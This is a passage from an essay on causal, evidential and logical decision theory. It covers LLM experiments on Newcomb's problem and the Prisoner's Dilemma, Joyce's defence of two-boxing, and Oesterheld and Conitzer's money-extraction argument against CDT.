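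*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* tested seven models on Newcomb's problem, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all seven took one box. The paper then cut the prize in box B from $1,000,000 to $1,001 to see whether the size of the stakes had swayed the models. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes.

EDT alone could explain this apparent hedging. With a 99% accurate predictor, an EDT agent expects about $991 from taking one box and $1,010 from taking both, so EDT also recommends taking both. It recommends one box only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek did this calculation and switched to taking both. Grok 4 reached about the same figures and still took one box. The author calls the test exploratory and found that small changes in wording altered how confident the models claimed to be.

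Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma instead of asking for their opinions. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it did, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but not at all at 100%.

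The models' written reasoning suggests why they differed. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate agent whose move it couldn't influence, as a CDT agent would. Other models read the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same move, and usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With the payoffs in Ada's games and a similarity of b, a player who reasons this way expects 2b from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates when b is above 50%. Kundu and colleagues used a second model to classify the reasoning, and it found appeals to superrationality in up to 96% of cases at high similarity, but rarely found concern for the players' combined welfare.

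Some of the cooperation is harder to explain as reasoning about correlated choices. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when the prompt stated only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference. A model that has learned to associate the word "similar" with cooperation could behave much like one that infers the other player's likely choice from its own.

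A system's answer to a questionnaire or its move in a single game doesn't show what successor it would build. A model might recommend one box because people who write about the problem online often do, and still write an ordinary expected-profit calculation into a trading program. An experimenter could learn more by asking a system to write an agent that will play for real stakes, and varying whether the agent's opponent reads the finished program or only an old record of the system that wrote it. A system that used CDT to choose its successor would write a program that cooperates with an opponent that reads the program and rewards cooperation, but defects against one that reads only the old record. A system that used EDT or LDT might write a program that cooperates with both.

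## Whether wanting to be another kind of agent counts against causal decision theory

Ada has good reason to rewrite herself before a predictor reads her code. Critics of CDT often treat this as evidence against the theory, since it seems odd for a correct theory of rational choice to recommend its own replacement. The philosopher James Joyce answered a version of this complaint in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage that Arbital quotes at length.

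In Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, a rich psychologist who predicts people very well stops you on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into your bank account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to take it. Rachel, a causal decision theorist, takes the bill and ends up with $1,000, while Irene refuses it and has $1,000,000. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that the psychologist knew she was the type who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she could have got.

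Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel admits that she would have been better off, but denies that this makes refusing rational. According to Joyce, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Rachel's options were nothing or $1,000, while Irene's were $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. With Irene's options, Rachel would still have wanted to take the $1,000.

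Joyce adds that Rachel can do nothing on Monday to change her type. Arbital replies that she is deciding her type at that moment, and is helpless only because she thinks she is. It cites Gary Drescher's observation that by raising your hand today, you settle whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to your raising it. Rachel can accept that her choice settles such facts about the past, but she would still say that the money in her account would have been the same if she had chosen differently, which is the claim her critics need to refute.

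### Rational irrationality

Allan Gibbard and William Harper famously explained why people like Irene get rich. If someone predicts behaviour well and pays for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, cautions that the psychologist pays people whom he expects to refuse the bill, whatever their reasons, so he isn't rewarding irrationality as such. Greene thinks a causal decision theorist should accept that rational agents end up poorer here, without complaining that the psychologist is biased against them.

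Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that briefly makes him very irrational, and the threats become useless because he no longer responds to them. His actions under the drug are irrational, even though it was rational to take it.

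Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, makes the same point about beliefs. If Omega will pay you millions for believing that Paris is in Ohio, you may have good reason to acquire that belief, but Paris is still in France. With the right rewards, it can be rational to turn yourself into almost anything. Carlsmith himself rejects CDT, but he thinks an argument from self-modification needs to be more specific, perhaps by considering only changes that are beneficial in a wide range of circumstances, or only problems that are fair.

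These examples show that we can't infer that an act is rational just because it was rational to become someone who would do it. They don't show that Rachel is right to take the bill. Everyone agrees the drugged man acts irrationally, but the dispute with Irene is about whether refusing the bill is irrational.

Schwarz offers a more general defence in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. He distinguishes a plan an agent could rationally settle on in advance, if she were sure to follow it, from a plan she could rationally carry out one choice at a time. An agent who can bind her later self controls what that self does, so she should pick the best plan. If her later self will choose freely, she should treat its choices like another person's. So he can accept binding oneself to take one box and still recommend that an agent who hasn't done so take both.

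### Judging dispositions instead of acts

Other philosophers have tried to connect the rationality of an act more closely to the rationality of being someone who would do it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier held that a disposition to decide in a certain way is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other, and that it is rational to act on a rational disposition. Edward McClennen (1990) described a "resolute chooser", who works out the best plan, resolves to follow it and later acts on that resolution.

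Greene thinks both proposals are incomplete. Gauthier's implies that we should follow the plan that was best at some earlier time, but Gauthier doesn't specify which time. Before Friday, Rachel's best plan is to refuse the bill, but after Friday, her best plan is to take it. McClennen's uses the time when the agent made her resolution, but Rachel has made no resolution if she first hears about the psychologist on Monday.

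Gauthier later adopted a narrower view, that an agent should follow a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. A rescued hitchhiker should therefore pay the driver, because she would have died if she hadn't been committed to paying. Someone whose threat has failed has no such reason to carry it out.

Meacham recommends the complete strategy that the agent would have chosen with the beliefs she had before receiving any evidence, whether or not she actually resolved to follow it. Greene points out that a causal version of this requires a strange probability. If the prediction was made at noon on 1 July 2017, an agent with no evidence must decide how likely it is that this moment is still in the future. If her answer is below about 0.1%, she should take both boxes. Ada faced the same threshold when her successor couldn't date the scan, but she had some evidence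 about the date.

Greene instead proposes testing decision theories as a pharmacologist tests medicines. If we vary people's acts and hold fixed everything those acts can't affect, taking the bill always leaves them $1,000 richer. If we vary their decision theories instead, people whose theory implies they should refuse it tend to get $1 million, because the psychologist's prediction depends on their theory. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene concludes that the two sides disagree about what to vary, and that the usual debate about causal and evidential expected utility is a distraction. His test also favours smoking in the lesion case, since neither the choice to smoke nor the theory behind it causes cancer.

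Greene prefers to vary theories rather than acts because he finds it odd to regard rationality as a handicap. If people have the same goals, abilities and luck, and their beliefs are accurate, we might expect the most rational to do best. Rachel could reply that she and Irene were not equally lucky, because only Irene had a million in her account. Greene would say that Irene's decision theory put it there. Both are right about the causes, so the experiment alone can't settle whether we should call acts or theories rational.

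### Does CDT need a second theory?

Logical decision theorists also object that CDT needs one theory for making decisions and another for the agents it would create. Arbital compares this to a rule of evidence that tells us to weigh every claim carefully unless it comes from Fred in accounting, whom we should always believe. We would distrust such an exception even if we had never caught Fred in a mistake.

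A causal decision theorist can answer that Ada ranks successors by the same rule she uses to rank any other options. The successor's program is complicated, but she needed no new principle to derive it. The objection is then that CDT produces complicated successors. That complexity matters to an engineer, but it doesn't show that Rachel chose wrongly.

LDT agents avoid this complication, since they want their successors to reason as they do. But Arbital concedes that the rule of choosing alphabetically also endorses itself, so self-endorsement is not enough to show that a decision theory is right. Arbital therefore also relies on the claim that LDT agents become rich in a wider range of problems than CDT agents do.

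Schwarz disputes this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In blackmail, for example, which agent does better depends on whether we compare single choices or whole lifetimes. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might care about the lifetime total, but in that case Schwarz would build a CDT agent with different goals. In Ada's Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent who cares equally about both players' payoffs adds 1 to their total by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so it cooperates with its twin by ordinary causal reasoning.

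The same change would make distant trade easy. An agent that valued libraries as much as gardens would give up one garden to build 100 libraries without needing anything in return. But Ada is choosing a successor to serve her own goals, so for her this change would be a serious mistake.

### Paying for a box that is probably empty

Rachel's best defence is that she made the most of a bad situation. But *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a problem in which a CDT agent could decline to play and lose nothing, but chooses to play and loses money on average. Other people would then have a reason to seek out CDT agents and exploit them.

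A seller offers Ada two boxes at $1 each. Ada can buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted Ada's choice and put $3 in each box she didn't expect Ada to buy. Both know that the seller's predictions are right 75% of the time, and Ada has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

Whichever box Ada buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so on average she receives $0.75 for her dollar and loses $0.25. EDT and LDT agents buy nothing.

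A CDT agent buys a box. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller expected her to buy nothing, the first box or the second. Her choice can't affect what the seller did, so she uses these probabilities whatever she is considering. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is full with a probability of 50% or more. Buying that box is worth at least

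0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Suppose Ada is sure that the seller expected her to buy a box, and thinks there is a 60% chance it was the first. She then thinks the second box is 60% likely to be full, so she expects to gain $0.80 by buying it. Once she has paid, she can infer from her own choice that the box is probably empty, and she wishes she had bought the first one. If she had planned to buy the first box instead, she would have regretted that for the same reason.

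### A certain loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier offer that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if Ada pays her $0.20. Ada can't commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

Ada could refuse both offers and lose nothing. But she knows on Monday that she will buy a box on Tuesday, and that whichever box she buys will probably be empty. She expects to lose $0.25 on the purchase, so she pays $0.20 to avoid it. A series of deals that together guarantee the buyer a loss is called a Dutch book. An EDT agent who knew on Monday that she would be using CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

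Suppose Ada can rewrite herself, so that on Monday she can either pay the $0.20 or install a successor whose action on Tuesday is set in advance. The seller, who predicts from her old code, has already taken this power into account and is still right 75% of the time. Ada treats the contents of the boxes as fixed, so she values a successor that buys the more promising box at $0.50 or more, and she installs it instead of paying. An observer who knew which box the successor would buy would expect it to lose $0.25, so being able to rewrite herself leaves Ada 5 cents worse off on average.

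She does better if she rewrites herself on Saturday and the seller reads the new code on Sunday. A successor that buys either box then loses $0.25 on average, and one that buys nothing loses nothing, so she installs the second. Son-of-CDT is therefore safe from sellers who read its code, but a seller who works only from the old code can still profit from it.

### How causal decision theorists can respond

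Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies, including that nobody could predict a true CDT agent well enough to run the scheme. But a seller who is right only 55% of the time could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. Ada would still expect to gain at least 5 cents, and the seller would make about 5.5 cents on average. People are at least this predictable in some games. By October 2020, one program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people online had reportedly won 61% more often than it had lost. Anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

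If Ada had a coin that the seller couldn't predict, she could use it to choose a box and gain $0.50 on average. But CDT never gives her a reason to toss it, because by her own probabilities a random box is worth no more than the better of the two. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if Ada uses one. Tossing the coin would then cause Ada to lose money, so she would choose a box without it and lose money as before.

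Some causal decision theorists might say that such problems are too contrived to be a fair test of CDT. This reply is awkward for people who use Newcomb's problem to explain what is distinctive about CDT, because Newcomb's problem is so similar to the ones being dismissed.

Schwarz's view of plans answers the Monday offer better, although he developed it for a different puzzle, the philosopher Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance. In that puzzle, a predictor puts $100 in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. A second box is always empty. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, while betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. An agent who is confident that the predictor expected her to take one box can take one, bet that the prediction was right and get $125 in total. But if she is correct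 about the prediction, taking both boxes and betting that it was wrong would have given her $175.

Ahmed argues that this undermines the case for two-boxing, which relies on the principle that we shouldn't choose an option if we know that another would leave us better off. Schwarz replies that the principle applies to single choices. When the agent picks the boxes, she knows she will later bet that the prediction was right, so the $175 isn't available to her. Two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would also have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone.

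Ada can say the same on Monday. She can't control what she will do on Tuesday, so paying $0.20 is the best she can do. Oesterheld and Conitzer object that in Newcomb's problem the predictor's scan explains why an agent's earlier and later preferences differ, whereas nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. Schwarz accepts that nothing relevant happens between the two stages of Newcomb Insurance either, but he thinks it is enough to explain the difference that the agent controls different choices at different times. This is a reasonable defence of what Ada does on Monday, but it doesn't justify what she does on Tuesday, when she makes a single free choice and buys a box she will immediately regret buying.

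Modifying CDT is also harder than it looks. Some philosophers require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent knows she will make it. None of Ada's options is ratifiable. If she knows she will buy one box, the other looks better, and if she knows she will buy nothing, both boxes are probably full.

An agent could instead follow the policy that CDT would have chosen before the first decision in the problem. This avoids the certain loss but still recommends buying a box when there is only one decision. Its advice also depends on irrelevant details. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. The best policy as of Thursday is to take one box, so that is what she should do. If she had no decision to make about the peppermint, her first decision would come after the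 scan, and she should take both boxes.

The most promising repair lets the agent use several sets of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value across them. Suppose Ada considers one set that gives the first box only a 25% chance of being full, and another that gives the second box the same chance. Each purchase is then worth −$0.25 at worst, so she buys nothing. She still takes both of Newcomb's boxes, because taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one under every set of probabilities.

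Oesterheld and Conitzer call their example "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", but acknowledge that using several sets of probabilities might avoid it. The example is therefore strong evidence against the standard form of CDT, but much weaker evidence that Rachel should have refused the bill. It also has little to do with wanting to be another kind of agent, because a CDT agent repaired in this way would still want to become a one-boxer if it expected to face Newcomb's predictor.

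### From self-modification to distant trade

Even if Ada's wish to change counts against CDT, it doesn't support trading with distant agents, because she wants to install son-of-CDT, which refuses such trades. Anyone who uses her preferences among successors as evidence about rationality has to consider all of them. If her willingness to pay for a successor that takes one box counts against CDT, then her willingness to pay to keep the clause about libraries out of her successor's code should count against LDT.

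A commenter on Carlsmith's essay imagines two committed causal decision theorists, Alice and Bob, who agree in conversation to make every commitment they would want in problems like Newcomb's. After much mathematics they arrive at something like LDT, without ever doubting CDT. Another commenter, dxu, replies that the result would be son-of-CDT, not LDT, and takes this to show that a CDT agent can't repair itself. But Alice and Bob would see something to repair only if they already believed that correlations from before the conversation should matter.

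Greene's experiments don't support distant trade either. He starts each experiment when the agent can first adopt a decision theory, and excludes predictions made before she was born. He says such predictions would test whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. This moves Ada's dividing moment back from 7am to the beginning of her life, so she should take one box even after a 6am scan. But no theory she could ever have adopted would affect a partner beyond her reach. If we vary her theory and hold that partner's decision fixed, she still loses one garden by building the libraries.

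The repaired form of CDT gives the same answer, since leaving out the clause is worth one more garden whatever the probabilities are. The distant partner also isn't exploiting Ada. She loses nothing she already had when she refuses to trade, so she can defend herself as Rachel did.

Logical decision theorists therefore need a separate argument, and the best one concerns an exact copy. Carlsmith imagines a deterministic AI that cares only about its own money. The authorities copy it perfectly, take the copy far away and give both identical inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. They choose at the same time, too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. A CDT agent takes the $1,000.

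Carlsmith calls defecting against one's copy "totally crazy". As in Rapoport's argument, the AI and its copy must act alike. Barring a malfunction, anything the AI writes on its whiteboard also appears on its copy's, so either each gets $1,000,000 or each gets $1,000. Nobody is rewarding irrationality here. The argument is just as good after the copying as before it, and it doesn't depend on what the AI would like to become.

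The commenter Dweomite objects that the argument rules out too much. The program is deterministic, so only one of Carlsmith's two results is consistent with its code. If we should ignore impossible results, we should ignore the other one too, which leaves nothing to choose between.

Arbital answers that some impossibilities are more obvious than others. Someone who hasn't noticed that 91 is 7 × 13 can sensibly ask what would follow if it were prime, but not what would follow if it were prime in one calculation and composite in another. Likewise, an AI that hasn't finished deliberating can ask what would follow if its program sent the money, but not what would follow if the program sent it in one room and kept it in the other. Arbital admits that a causal decision theorist can reply that she is imagining a different physical movement in one room and isn't thinking about programs. That reply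 is consistent, but it requires her to base her choice on a combination of moves that she is certain won't occur. I think Carlsmith's argument is therefore stronger than any argument from her wish to be a different kind of agent.

Whether the argument extends to partners who aren't copies is much less clear. Schwarz tests functional decision theory with a case he calls Procreation. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the son probably wouldn't exist, so he concludes that following it means having them. A CDT agent in his place remains childless and has a better life. A commenter objects that the father's own existence was not at stake in the same way, so the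 two men faced different problems. Schwarz answers that the son needs only some reason to believe that the problems were the same. The recommendations of functional decision theory therefore depend on when two decisions count as the same.

Ada wants gardens and her distant partner wants libraries, so there is no obvious contradiction in supposing that she helps and it doesn't. A logical decision theorist could say that they share a short piece of reasoning, such as a calculation of whether to give up a little to help others if everyone who reasons this way does the same. If Ada would give up one garden for the chance of gaining 100, only a little over 1% of possible partners would need to share that reasoning for helping to be worthwhile.

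But Ada would need evidence that distant agents share this calculation, and similar behaviour isn't enough. Two species might both be generous because they evolved under similar conditions. The correlation between them would then be like the one between smoking and cancer in the lesion case, which an LDT agent ignores because it comes from a common cause. Schwarz also asks whether we should hold an algorithm's answers to other problems fixed when we suppose that it answered one problem differently. Ada is deciding whether to give up a garden for libraries, while her partner is deciding whether to give up a library for gardens. If we treat these as separate problems and hold the partner's answer fixed, an LDT agent in Ada's position would leave out the clause too.
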